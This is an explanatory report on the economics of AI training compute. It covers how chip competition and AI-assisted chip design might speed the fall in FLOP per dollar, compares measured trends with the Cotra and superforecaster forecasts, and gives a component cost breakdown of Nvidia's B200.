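# Chip competition and AI-assisted chip design as ways to make training compute cheaper faster

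## What sets the price of training compute

Training compute is the arithmetic that computers do to train an AI model. A large language model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. For the largest models, these adjustments take so many multiplications and additions that the arithmetic alone costs tens of millions of dollars or more. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4 used up about $40 million of hardware and electricity. It also found that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

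The price of compute has been falling for decades, and forecasts of AI progress usually assume it will keep falling at the past rate. Two developments could make it fall faster. More companies now design and manufacture AI chips, and this competition might force prices down. AI systems have also begun to help design and manufacture chips, which might make the chips better or cheaper to produce. How much either development could lower the price of compute depends on what buyers are paying for.

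### Operations per dollar

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that the computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. A training run takes a certain number of FLOP, and a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second, written FLOP/s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and its costs, uses these units and takes each chip's peak speed from the maker's datasheet.

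A chip works faster on shorter numbers, so the 8-bit speed on its datasheet is typically about double the 16-bit speed. Comparing two chips' speeds means little unless both are for the same number format. Nvidia's datasheets also list a "with sparsity" speed, which is twice the ordinary ("dense") speed but applies only when many of the numbers are zero. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, tells its customers to ignore the sparsity figure.

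No chip reaches its peak speed in real training, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Engineers call the share of peak speed that a chip reaches "model FLOPs utilization". *Performance metrics*, a documentation page for the MaxText training library, defines it as the operations per second that the model strictly requires, divided by the hardware's peak. Meta reported 38–43% for its Llama 3.1 model.

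Multiply the peak by that share and by the time the chip spends working, and the result is the number of useful operations in the chip's life:

lifetime operations = peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × seconds in use

Divide by everything the owner pays, and the result is the price of compute, turned upside down:

FLOP per dollar = lifetime operations / (purchase price + running costs)

Nvidia's H100, for some years the standard chip for training frontier models, has a dense 16-bit peak of just under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If it achieves 40% of that for 35,000 hours, or four years of nonstop work, it performs about 5 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI puts its 2023 price at $30,000. The chip draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, so four years of electricity costs about $2,300 at the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and 14% overhead for cooling and power distribution that Epoch AI uses for US data centres. The owner therefore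 gets roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar spent on the chip and its electricity.

Some estimates give compute per dollar for a single year of use. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar, also based on the H100. That matches the FLOP an H100 would perform in a year at full peak, divided by its purchase price. Two published figures are therefore directly comparable only if both or neither adjust for the share of peak performance achieved, and if both cover a year or both cover the chip's lifetime.

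The time in use is the least certain term. Chips tend to become obsolete before they break, so Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value as fast as newer hardware improves, which leaves a chip with about 72% of its value after a year. They count only the value lost during a training run as part of its cost. This is why GPT-4's hardware could cost an estimated $800 million to acquire while the training run cost $40 million. Annual costs depend heavily on the assumed lifespan. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, but this rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

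If compute starts getting cheaper faster, existing chips also lose value faster, so their owners have to recover the purchase price over fewer years.

### From designer to developer

Many companies help make a frontier chip, and nearly all of them add a profit on top of their costs. The process starts with a chip designer. Nvidia, the largest designer, owns no chip factories. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company uses foundries such as TSMC and Samsung to produce its silicon, buys memory from SK hynix, Micron and Samsung, and hires contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron for assembly and testing.

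The foundry prints circuits onto 12-inch silicon discs called wafers, and each wafer yields dozens of logic dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic dies. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. So about 34 cents of each dollar a designer pays TSMC covers production costs.

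Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. Their profits are currently even larger. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating margin of 80% for the same quarter, although that covers all its products, not just HBM.

Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one module. Most AI chips use TSMC's CoWoS process for this. The step is risky because a package that fails its test also wastes the dies and memory inside it, as Epoch AI notes in its cost estimates. Packaging is also slow. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before it is sold, and that its logic wafer is finished about two weeks before that.

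The chip designer then sets a price, and Nvidia's is far above its cost. NVIDIA (2026) reported a gross margin of 75% for the quarter to January 2026. Google and Amazon avoid that margin by designing custom accelerators, mainly for their own data centres, but they still pay other companies for help. Broadcom helps Google turn its designs into finished chips, and Marvell and Alchip do similar work for Amazon, typically for a smaller margin than Nvidia's.

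AI developers cannot use a bare module, so server builders add ordinary processors, circuit boards, power supplies and cooling, and network suppliers link the servers into a cluster. In the frontier training runs up to 2023 that Cottier and colleagues studied, AI chips made up on average 44% of the cost of hardware and energy. The rest of the server, including the builder's markup, made up 29%, the cluster network 17%, and energy about a tenth.

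Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of building a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, from land to electrical equipment. Electricity is a smaller part of the cost than public debate would suggest. Based on Epoch AI's inputs for a one-gigawatt site, it comes to about $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion annual cost.

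AI developers either own their hardware or rent it. Renting adds the cloud company's profit, and when Cottier and colleagues priced training runs at public rental rates, the costs were about twice as high on average as when they assumed the developer owned the hardware. They think the rental figures overstate what large developers pay, since most own their hardware or have private deals. The developer's engineers also affect the price of compute, because their software largely determines what share of peak performance the chips achieve.

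### Cost, profit and the two routes

The selling price of a chip splits into production cost and gross profit:

price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a gross margin of about 80% on that chip, the successor to the H100 generation. The formula then gives a price of $6,400 / 0.2, or $32,000. (Nvidia's company-wide margin is lower, probably in part because it sells most of these chips inside larger systems that earn less.)

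Part of gross profit pays for research and development, including the salaries of the people who design the chip and write its software, because production cost excludes these expenses. In Nvidia's fiscal 2026, research and other overheads took about 11 cents of each dollar of revenue, leaving about 60 cents of operating profit.

Competition among chip designers lowers prices mainly by reducing the designer's margin. A rival with a comparable chip can undercut Nvidia without any advance in technology, and Nvidia tells its investors that competing products have already led to lower selling prices than it expected. Even eliminating a 75% margin would only cut the price to a quarter of its old level, which would double FLOP per dollar twice. In practice, the gain would be smaller because designers need some margin to pay their engineers.

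The same reasoning applies to Nvidia's suppliers. Nvidia's production cost includes the profits of TSMC and SK hynix. New foundries or memory makers could squeeze those profits, which would appear in Nvidia's accounts as cheaper production even though the saving came from suppliers' margins. Conversely, when memory is scarce, a chip designer may give up some margin only for its supplier to raise prices.

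AI-assisted design and fabrication affect the other terms. A smaller die or a higher yield (the share of dies and packages that work) lowers production cost. A better circuit or manufacturing process raises the operations per chip. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes past growth in chip speed to both manufacturing, which put more transistors on each chip, and designs specialised for AI. Cheaper design work lowers research spending, which is not part of production cost, so it makes compute cheaper only if the designer passes on the saving or uses it to produce better chips sooner.

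More operations per chip are worth more to a buyer than an equivalent price cut. If a new chip does twice the work at the same price and power, the buyer needs half as many chips for a given job, and roughly half the servers, network equipment and building space. If the chip's price halves instead, those other costs stay the same. Technical improvement can also lower the price of compute much further than competition can. *GATE* sets a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar, based on the physical limits of today's type of transistor and the price of energy. That is 100,000 times its starting value, or nearly 17 doublings. The ceiling is a rough estimate, but even if it is a hundred times too high, about ten doublings would remain, compared with two from competition among designers.

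### One-off gains and lasting changes in rate

Forecasters usually state progress as a doubling time, the number of years in which FLOP per dollar doubles. If FLOP per dollar grows by a fraction g each year, the doubling time is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Growth of 49% a year, Epoch AI's estimate for chips sold from 2023 to 2025, gives 0.693 / 0.399, or about 1.7 years.

Suppose competition pushes the gross margin on AI chips from 75% down to 50% while production cost stays the same. The price falls from four times the cost to twice the cost, so a dollar buys twice as many operations. If this happens gradually over five years, it adds one doubling to the 5 / 1.7, or 2.9, that the trend of doubling every 1.7 years would deliver alone. The total is 3.9 doublings in five years, which is a doubling time of about 1.3 years.

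Once the margin settles at 50%, the doubling time returns to 1.7 years. This is a one-off gain: buyers keep the lower price permanently, but prices later improve no faster than they would have anyway. A lasting change in rate would keep the doubling time short. The two cases are identical for the first five years of this example and then diverge quickly, so someone measuring the trend in year five might well mistake the one-off gain for a lasting change.

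| Years from start | Old trend (1.7 years) | Old trend plus one-off halving of price | Lasting change to 1.27 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8× | 15× | 15× |
| 10 | 59× | 118× | 236× |
| 15 | 450× | 910× | 3,600× |

*Growth in FLOP per dollar since the start.*

The example somewhat overstates the effect of competition, because it halves the price of the chip and not the price of the whole system. If chips are 44% of the cost of compute, halving their price cuts the total by 22%, so a dollar buys 28% more compute, a little over a third of a doubling. The average doubling time over five years would then be about 1.5 years, assuming the system as a whole was otherwise on the 1.7-year trend. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the Bernstein analyst Rasgon similarly calculated that if the chips in a data centre carried margins of around 50%, as custom accelerators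 do, the same capital would buy nearly 19% more racks of servers.

AI hardware has had one-off gains before. Developers used to train models with 32-bit numbers, then moved to 16 bits and in some cases to 8, and each step let chips do more operations per second. Cottier and colleagues call such improvements one-time and leave them out of their growth rate, because a number cannot have less than one bit.

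Every trend in computing arguably consists of one-off gains. Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was a long series of separate inventions, each of which helped once. Being one-off is therefore no reason to leave a gain out of a forecast, since the smooth historical rate already includes many such gains. The more important question is whether another gain of similar size is likely to follow. Transistor gains kept coming for about half a century, whereas cutting profit margins can double the compute a dollar buys at most twice.

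Both AI-assisted design and competition could lower the price once or change how fast it falls. An AI program that finds a tighter circuit layout may save some silicon only once, whereas AI that makes every new generation of chips arrive sooner would make the price fall faster for as long as it kept doing so. Competition could speed up or slow the decline, because more companies would try more designs but each would have a thinner profit margin to fund research.

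## Measured trends and forecasts of operations per dollar

To judge whether competition or AI-assisted design is making compute cheaper faster, a forecaster needs to know how fast its price was already falling. Published estimates of the doubling time for operations per dollar range from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted, and the best estimates differ less than they appear to.

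### GPUs released from 2006 to 2021

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, writing for Epoch AI, measured the trend in price-performance using more chips than earlier studies had. They merged two datasets of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer graphics that AI researchers later adopted for training. They dropped GPUs from before 2006, whose performance figures they could not check, which left 470 from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. They then divided each GPU's 32-bit speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend.

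Across all 470 GPUs, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 that AI researchers had used to train notable models, the doubling time was 2.07 years. For the GPUs that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, it was 2.95 years.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu advised against using 2.07 years as the doubling time for AI. That figure came from only 26 chips, so its difference from the overall trend could easily be chance. The older GPUs in the group also offered middling value for their time, while the newest were among the best available. Part of the apparent progress may therefore have come from AI labs choosing better GPUs, not from improvements in the chips. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu settled on about 2.5 years, and thought anything below two years or above three implausible. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for machine-learning GPUs was 2.1 years, almost the same as the earlier 2.07.

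### AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025

The current estimate, which Epoch AI published in August 2026, is growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. It uses a different method. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

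A chip that takes half of all spending therefore has half the weight in the average. The data cover 24 chips, and the 90% interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives the same rate.

Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, because most spending went to the H100, whose price barely changed. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, also contributed to the earlier slow growth because it gives about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's figures, the H20 took a tenth of spending in the second quarter of 2024, which lowered that quarter's average by about 7%.

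Three years with one big jump are weak evidence for a growth rate, because the measured rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. There was almost no progress in the first half of the period, followed by growth equivalent to a doubling every year. But a longer comparison gives the same overall rate. According to Epoch AI, the GB300, the Blackwell chip that accounted for most of the spending at the end of 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's 2016 P100, after inflation. That is 5.2 doublings in about nine years, or one every 1.7 years.

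Training budgets offer a rougher check. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that compute per dollar has grown about 1.4-fold a year, doubling in a little under two years.

### Why the estimates differ

| Measurement | Chips | Arithmetic | Doubling time (years) |
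|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, all GPUs | 470 | 32-bit | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, GPUs used in AI | 26 | 32-bit | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, best value each month | 57 | 32-bit | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, GPUs with 16-bit data | 91 | 16-bit | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) |
| Epoch AI, chips sold 2023–2025 | 24 | Adjusted for number format | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) |

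*Intervals are 95% for Hobbhahn and Besiroglu and 90% for Epoch AI's newer estimate.*

The estimates differ partly in how they count operations. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu counted 32-bit operations, while the newer estimate multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. An earlier study by Bergal (2019) found that price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years in 16-bit, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit chips that multiply and add in a single step, but the last figure rested on nine data points. With 91 GPUs, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found no significant difference between 16-bit and 32-bit.

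Weighting probably matters more. The older study gives a graphics card that no AI developer bought the same weight as the most popular training chip of its day. It also uses one list price per model, whereas Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid. A spending-weighted average changes only when buyers switch to newer chips.

Average performance per dollar also changes when buyers switch suppliers. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's margin, but prices Google's and Amazon's custom accelerators at what those companies pay to have them made. If spending shifted from Nvidia to custom accelerators, measured performance per dollar would rise even if no chip had improved. This one-off gain from competition would look like faster technical progress. Switching does not explain the trend so far, because the average rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2025,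 while performance per dollar of Nvidia's best-selling chip rose 2.9-fold.

Inflation accounts for little of the gap. The 49% growth rate is in constant 2025 dollars. Without adjusting for inflation, growth is 45% a year and the doubling time is about 1.9 years instead of 1.7. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu mention no inflation adjustment, so 1.9 years is the fairer figure to compare with theirs. It differs only slightly from their 2.07 years for GPUs used in AI, and both estimates have wide intervals. The measurements are therefore compatible with a steady rate of progress since well before the current AI boom.

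### How much comes from shorter numbers

Epoch AI adjusts for the number format, so the 49% leaves out most of what developers gain by training with shorter numbers. If a chip does twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, its adjusted performance stays the same. A developer who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training over those three years gained one doubling on top of the 49% a year, so the raw operations they could buy with a dollar grew by about 88% a year and doubled every 1.1 years.

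If a chip's 4-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed, the adjustment counts the excess as progress, even though a developer who still trains in 16-bit gets no benefit. Some of the measured growth could come from this excess.

Shortening the numbers used in training cannot keep doubling operations per dollar for long. From 8 bits, a designer can halve the length only three more times, which leaves a single bit. If each halving doubled the speed, the three together would match about five years of the current trend. Training would probably fail before that point, because very short numbers are too coarse to record the small adjustments it makes. A forecaster who extrapolates raw operations per dollar without adjusting for number format is therefore projecting a gain that can be repeated only a few more times.

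### Cotra's price path

Forecasters had to guess the future rate well before these data existed. The most influential guess is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would transform the economy. The model multiplies FLOP per dollar by the amount a developer would spend, then adjusts for algorithmic progress, which lowers the number of operations training requires. Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years from 2025 and level off by 2100, after growing about a millionfold.

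The 2.5-year doubling time was a compromise between a slow recent trend and a faster, older one. Cotra thought that FLOP per dollar had doubled every three to four years between about 2008 and 2018, much more slowly than in earlier decades. The slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in silicon manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived several changes of technology, so it seemed wrong to project the slow decade over most of a century. Cotra described the hardware forecasts as the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken" and said that a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change them.

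*Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), by the researcher Lennart Heim, sets out the improvements that Cotra thought possible over about 20 years:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chip designs specialised for deep learning | 6 |
| Chip companies spreading research costs over longer product cycles | 2 |
| Buyers spreading the purchase price over a longer useful life | 2 |
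| Economies of scale, specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |

These factors multiply to a 144-fold improvement, or 7.2 doublings, at an average of one every 2.8 years. The factor of six combines a threefold saving from spending less on moving data and a twofold gain from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit.

The last three rows, worth a factor of eight, are mostly economic, and the two that depend on longer product cycles and longer useful lives need technical progress to slow down first. Heim summarizes this as hardware first getting better and then getting cheaper. In reply to a reader's question, Heim explained that if chip companies replace their products less often, they can recover each design's research costs over more years, and competition should then push the price down. Competition's only role in this reasoning is to pass the savings on research to buyers.

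That saving now looks smaller than a factor of two. Nvidia spends 11 cents per dollar of revenue on research and other overheads, so removing them all would lower the price by about a ninth. Its operating profit is much larger and gives competitors more room to undercut its prices, but the list omits it.

Heim adds reasons why progress could be faster than transistor counts suggest. When a market is large enough, companies can afford to build chips for one job. Bitcoin miners, for example, run one fixed calculation over and over on dedicated chips that are orders of magnitude more efficient than general ones. The AI market is large enough to fund such chips, but model designs keep changing, so there is not yet a fixed calculation to build them for. If designs settled on a few basic operations, more specialised chips could follow. Optical computing or another new technology could also replace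 today's chips.

The same analysis also gives reasons for caution. Since about 2005, adding transistors has sped up ordinary processors less than it used to. Dedicated chips cost far more to develop. Once chips become cheap enough, electricity could become the main cost, and cheaper chips would then help less. Heim also points out that FLOP/s per dollar measures only arithmetic, although memory and the connections between chips often limit a system's performance.

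### What the superforecasters expected

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people made forecasts about possible catastrophes and the technologies behind them. Eighty were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. One question was about the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

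*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) converts the XPT forecasters' answers into the units of Cotra's model. Cotra revised her starting point in 2022, so there are three forecasts to compare, which are her original, her revision and the XPT's.

| Forecast | FLOP per dollar | Doubling time afterwards (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | 2.5 |
| Cotra, revised 2022 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 2.5 |
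| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) | 4.1 (2.6 to 7.5) |

Between 2024 and 2050, FLOP per dollar would grow about 1,350-fold at Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years and about 80-fold at the superforecasters' 4.1 years. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' forecasts into Cotra's model, its median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The two main causes of that delay were slower growth in spending, which contributed most, and the slower fall in the price of compute.

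The forecasts differ partly because Cotra included gains specific to machine learning, such as lower-precision numbers and less data movement, which the tournament question did not cover. For the later decades, Cotra and the tournament forecasters disagree mostly about how likely a new technology such as optical computing is to take over.

In the arguments that Hadshar collected from Cotra and the tournament teams, nobody claims that more chip designers or more foundries would lower the price, and nobody mentions Nvidia's profit margin. The teams come closest to discussing market structure when they worry that a war in Taiwan could raise prices and that moving chip manufacturing to the United States could take decades. Other reasons for pessimism include physical limits, scarce materials, weak demand for more efficient chips, and a shift in designers' attention from arithmetic to memory.

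The only mention of AI's own contribution is one team's note that applying advanced AI to the problem "could transformatively decrease prices in an unpredictable way". The team did not say whether the AI would design chips, run factories or invent new kinds of hardware, and gave no number. The superforecasters' figure of 4.1 years is therefore very weak evidence about either chip competition or AI-assisted chip design, and is best read as a guess about how the old trend would continue.

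### How the forecasts have done

Both forecasts of the level of FLOP per dollar looked too low within a year. In 2023 Epoch AI estimated that the best GPU delivered 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. That was six times the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024, well above the top of their range, and higher than Cotra's revised figure for 2025. In a second post, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* (2023), Hadshar extrapolated Epoch AI's number to about 6 × 10¹⁸ for 2025 and judged that both forecasts were wrong but that Cotra's would be closer.

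Sales data now allow a better check. At its 2025 price of $26,000, an H100 delivers about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar over four years at 40% of its peak performance. According to Epoch AI's figures, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.3 times as much at the end of 2024 (roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP) and 2.3 times as much at the end of 2025 (roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP).

The superforecasters' forecast for 2024 was too low by a factor of about 3.5. If anything, this understates their error, because the question was about the cheapest compute on a widely used processor, not the average. Cotra's revised forecast for 2025 is only about 15% too low.

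The accuracy of Cotra's forecasts depends, however, on which costs are counted. Her number came from rental prices, which cover servers, networking, buildings and power as well as chips. If chips are 44% of the total cost, as in the training runs that Cottier and colleagues studied, the average at the end of 2025 falls to about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, and the revised forecast was too high by a factor of nearly two. The original 2020 forecast was too low by a factor of between 5 and 11, whether or not these other costs are counted.

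Cotra's 2020 forecast of compute per dollar was wrong mostly in its starting point. She based that estimate on the V100, an Nvidia chip that was about to be replaced by one offering two to three times as much compute per dollar. She also used public rental prices, although large companies paid two to three times less, and assumed that developers reached a third of peak speed, when the figure had risen to about half. Together, the three corrections raise the estimate roughly ninefold, which is more than three doublings, or eight years of progress at her assumed rate.

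The superforecasters made a similar mistake. In a summary that Hadshar quotes, one team acknowledged that five of its eight forecasters had relied on faulty data. Many forecasters took their prices from an outdated Wikipedia article, and so predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule that extended the existing trend on the first 38 tournament questions to resolve. Superforecasters also badly underestimated AI, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for experts in the field. For chip prices, it would have been hard to make a more accurate forecast than a trend line fitted to good data.

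The forecast growth rates run to 2050 and 2100, so it is too early to score them. Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years corresponds to growth of 32% a year, and the superforecasters' 4.1 years to 18%. Both look slow so far compared with the measured 49%, although the measured period ends just after a jump.

The price path turned out not to matter much for Cotra's overall forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that Cotra was close on the growth of FLOP per dollar and of spending. The big error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year but which turned out to be about 200%.

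### Splitting future progress into its parts

None of these forecasts separates better chips from thinner margins. An estimate from an online discussion among AI forecasters does, by splitting FLOP per dollar into two terms:

FLOP per dollar = FLOP per unit of chip area × chip area per dollar

The first term, FLOP per unit of area, depends on technology. The forecaster estimates that it has grown about 1.35-fold a year with the number format held constant. Denser transistors contributed about 1.25-fold, and better use of each transistor by Nvidia's designers contributed about 1.1-fold. By this estimate, manufacturing has contributed considerably more than design, which bears on where AI assistance could help most. The forecaster expects growth to slow to about 1.25-fold a year up to 2045, assuming that nobody builds AI able to match humans in all areas before then.

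The second term depends on costs and profits. The forecaster expects manufacturing to get about 5% cheaper each year and Nvidia's margin to gradually disappear, a one-off fourfold gain that is worth about 7% a year when spread over 20 years. Multiplying all the terms gives growth in operations per dollar of about 1.4-fold a year, or a doubling time of 2.0 years. Without the fall in margins, the doubling time would be 2.5 years.

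If the margin disappeared in five years instead of 20, FLOP per dollar would double every 1.3 years during those five years and every 2.5 years after that. The total gain by 2045 would be the same, but developers would have most of it by the early 2030s.

A fourfold gain is too much to expect, because designers need to keep some margin and the gain applies only to the chip. Another participant replied that Nvidia's margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, so eliminating it would give buyers a third more compute per dollar. The same participant had earlier put all the avoidable margins at up to 60% of the cost of a training system, which would allow a 2.5-fold gain, but that estimate assumed a 90% gross margin on whole servers. If chips make up 44% of the cost and carry a 75% margin, eliminating that margin gives a gain of about 1.5-fold. Spread over 20 years, this shortens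 the doubling time from 2.5 years to 2.4, if the rest of the system gets cheaper at the same pace as the chips.

The participants also debated whether technical improvement will continue. Denser transistors have required ever larger research budgets, and AI chips now bring in a growing share of the money. One participant argued that if spending on AI chips stopped growing, research spending would too, and improvement could fall to almost nothing, though sales of phones and other devices might pay for enough research. Another replied that the price of compute had kept falling for decades, even though it was always hard to predict what would keep it falling. Even a modest slowdown in the growth of FLOP per unit of area, from 25% to 17% a year, would cancel the entire fourfold gain from lower margins over 20 years.

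## What a frontier AI chip costs to make

The silicon that does the arithmetic is one of the cheaper parts of a frontier chip. Epoch AI attributes about $900 of the $6,400 production cost of Nvidia's B200 to its two logic dies. Splitting FLOP per dollar into operations per unit of chip area and chip area per dollar therefore gives the false impression that buyers mostly pay for this silicon.

Nvidia does not publish the cost of individual chips, so Epoch AI based its estimate on press reports, analysts' figures for the parts, and company accounts, including TSMC's.

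| Part | Cost | Share | Cost including failed packages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% | $3,700 | 57% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% | – | – |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% | $1,100 | 18% |
| Auxiliary parts | $500 | 8% | $500 | 8% |

*Production cost of a B200. The last two columns charge the losses to the dies and the memory in proportion to their cost.*

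The auxiliary parts category covers the circuit board, power-delivery hardware, final assembly and testing. Its $500 figure is the total cost minus the cost of the other items.

### From wafer to die

Each of the B200's two logic dies has an area of about 800 mm². TSMC makes them on wafers 300 mm across, which have an area of about 70,700 mm², or enough for 88 dies. Rectangles do not fit neatly into a circle, though, and any die that crosses the edge is useless. A standard approximation subtracts these:

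dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

With a wafer diameter d of 300 mm and a die area A of 800 mm², this gives 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65 dies per wafer.

Many of the 65 dies will not work, because a tiny defect can ruin a die, and larger dies are more likely to contain one. Epoch AI takes 60% as the most likely yield, which leaves 39 working dies. It puts the price of the wafer at $17,000, so each working die costs $17,000 / 39, or about $440, and the pair costs about $870.

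The published figure of $900 is slightly higher, probably because it reflects yields from 40% to 70%, a range that extends further below 60% than above it. The pair would cost about $1,310 at a 40% yield and about $750 at 70%. The outermost 3 mm of the wafer may also be unusable, which would reduce the number of dies from 65 to 62 and add about $45 to the cost of the pair.

At TSMC's usual gross margin of about two-thirds, the two dies cost TSMC itself only about $300 to make.

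### Memory, packaging and failed packages

The B200 has 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory. At $15 per gigabyte, the most likely price in the estimate, the memory costs $2,880. The full range of $14 to $17 per gigabyte gives $2,690 to $3,260. Memory makers negotiate prices with each customer, and these can vary a lot with the size and length of the contract.

The dies and the memory exchange data too quickly for conventional packaging. In TSMC's CoWoS process, they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense, short wiring. The H100's interposer is a single piece of silicon. The Blackwell package is much larger, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says silicon is harder to handle at that size, which lowers the yield. TSMC therefore packages Blackwell chips with CoWoS-L, a newer version of CoWoS that replaces most of the silicon with an organic material and connects the dies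 with small silicon bridges.

TSMC does not disclose what it charges for this, so Epoch AI works down from TSMC's revenue:

packaging cost per chip = advanced packaging revenue × CoWoS share × Nvidia's share of CoWoS revenue / Blackwell chips shipped

The packaging estimate assumes that CoWoS accounts for 70–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging revenue, that Nvidia uses 63–70% of CoWoS capacity, and that Nvidia ships 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell chips. Nvidia's packages are probably more complex than average, so its share of CoWoS revenue may be up to 1.3 times its share of capacity. The resulting packaging cost is about $1,100 per chip.

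That may be a little low. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents a later dataset on chip components, puts the price of a CoWoS-L wafer at about $17,000. At that price, a package costs $1,100 only if each wafer yields about 15 working packages. But two logic dies and eight stacks of memory cover at least 2,500 mm², and by the formula above only about 15 packages of that size fit on a wafer, so all of them would have to work. If a fifth of them failed, each working package would cost closer to $1,400.

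Packaging failures also raise the cost of the dies and memory, which per working chip is

(cost of dies + cost of memory) / packaging yield

Suppose TSMC assembles 100 B200 packages and 80 pass the final test. The 20 failures destroy 40 working logic dies and 3,840 GB of memory, worth about $75,000 in total. That adds about $940 to the cost of each good package. Memory accounts for more than three-quarters of the loss, so higher memory prices also make each packaging failure more expensive.

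The estimate applies this loss only to the dies and the memory. The packaging cost already includes failures, because it is Nvidia's total packaging spending divided by the number of good chips. The loss doesn't apply to auxiliary parts because they are added only after the package passes its test.

### How certain the estimate is

Most of the inputs are ranges, and Epoch AI combines them with a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates what a B200 would cost to make with those values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. For its later dataset, Epoch AI ran 10,000 draws and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the results, according to its *FAQ*.

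The simulation draws die yield and memory price from triangular distributions, so values near the most likely one come up more often than values near either end of the range. A die yield near 60%, for example, is much more common than one near 40%.

The website Live in the Future gives the estimate's overall range as $5,700 to $7,300, which is narrower than the range from adding up the best or worst case for every input. Even with packaging and auxiliary parts at their central values, a B200 would cost about $5,200 if die yield, packaging yield and memory price were all at their most favourable, and about $8,600 if all three were at their least favourable. Such extremes are rare in the simulation because an extreme value for one input usually comes with average values for the others.

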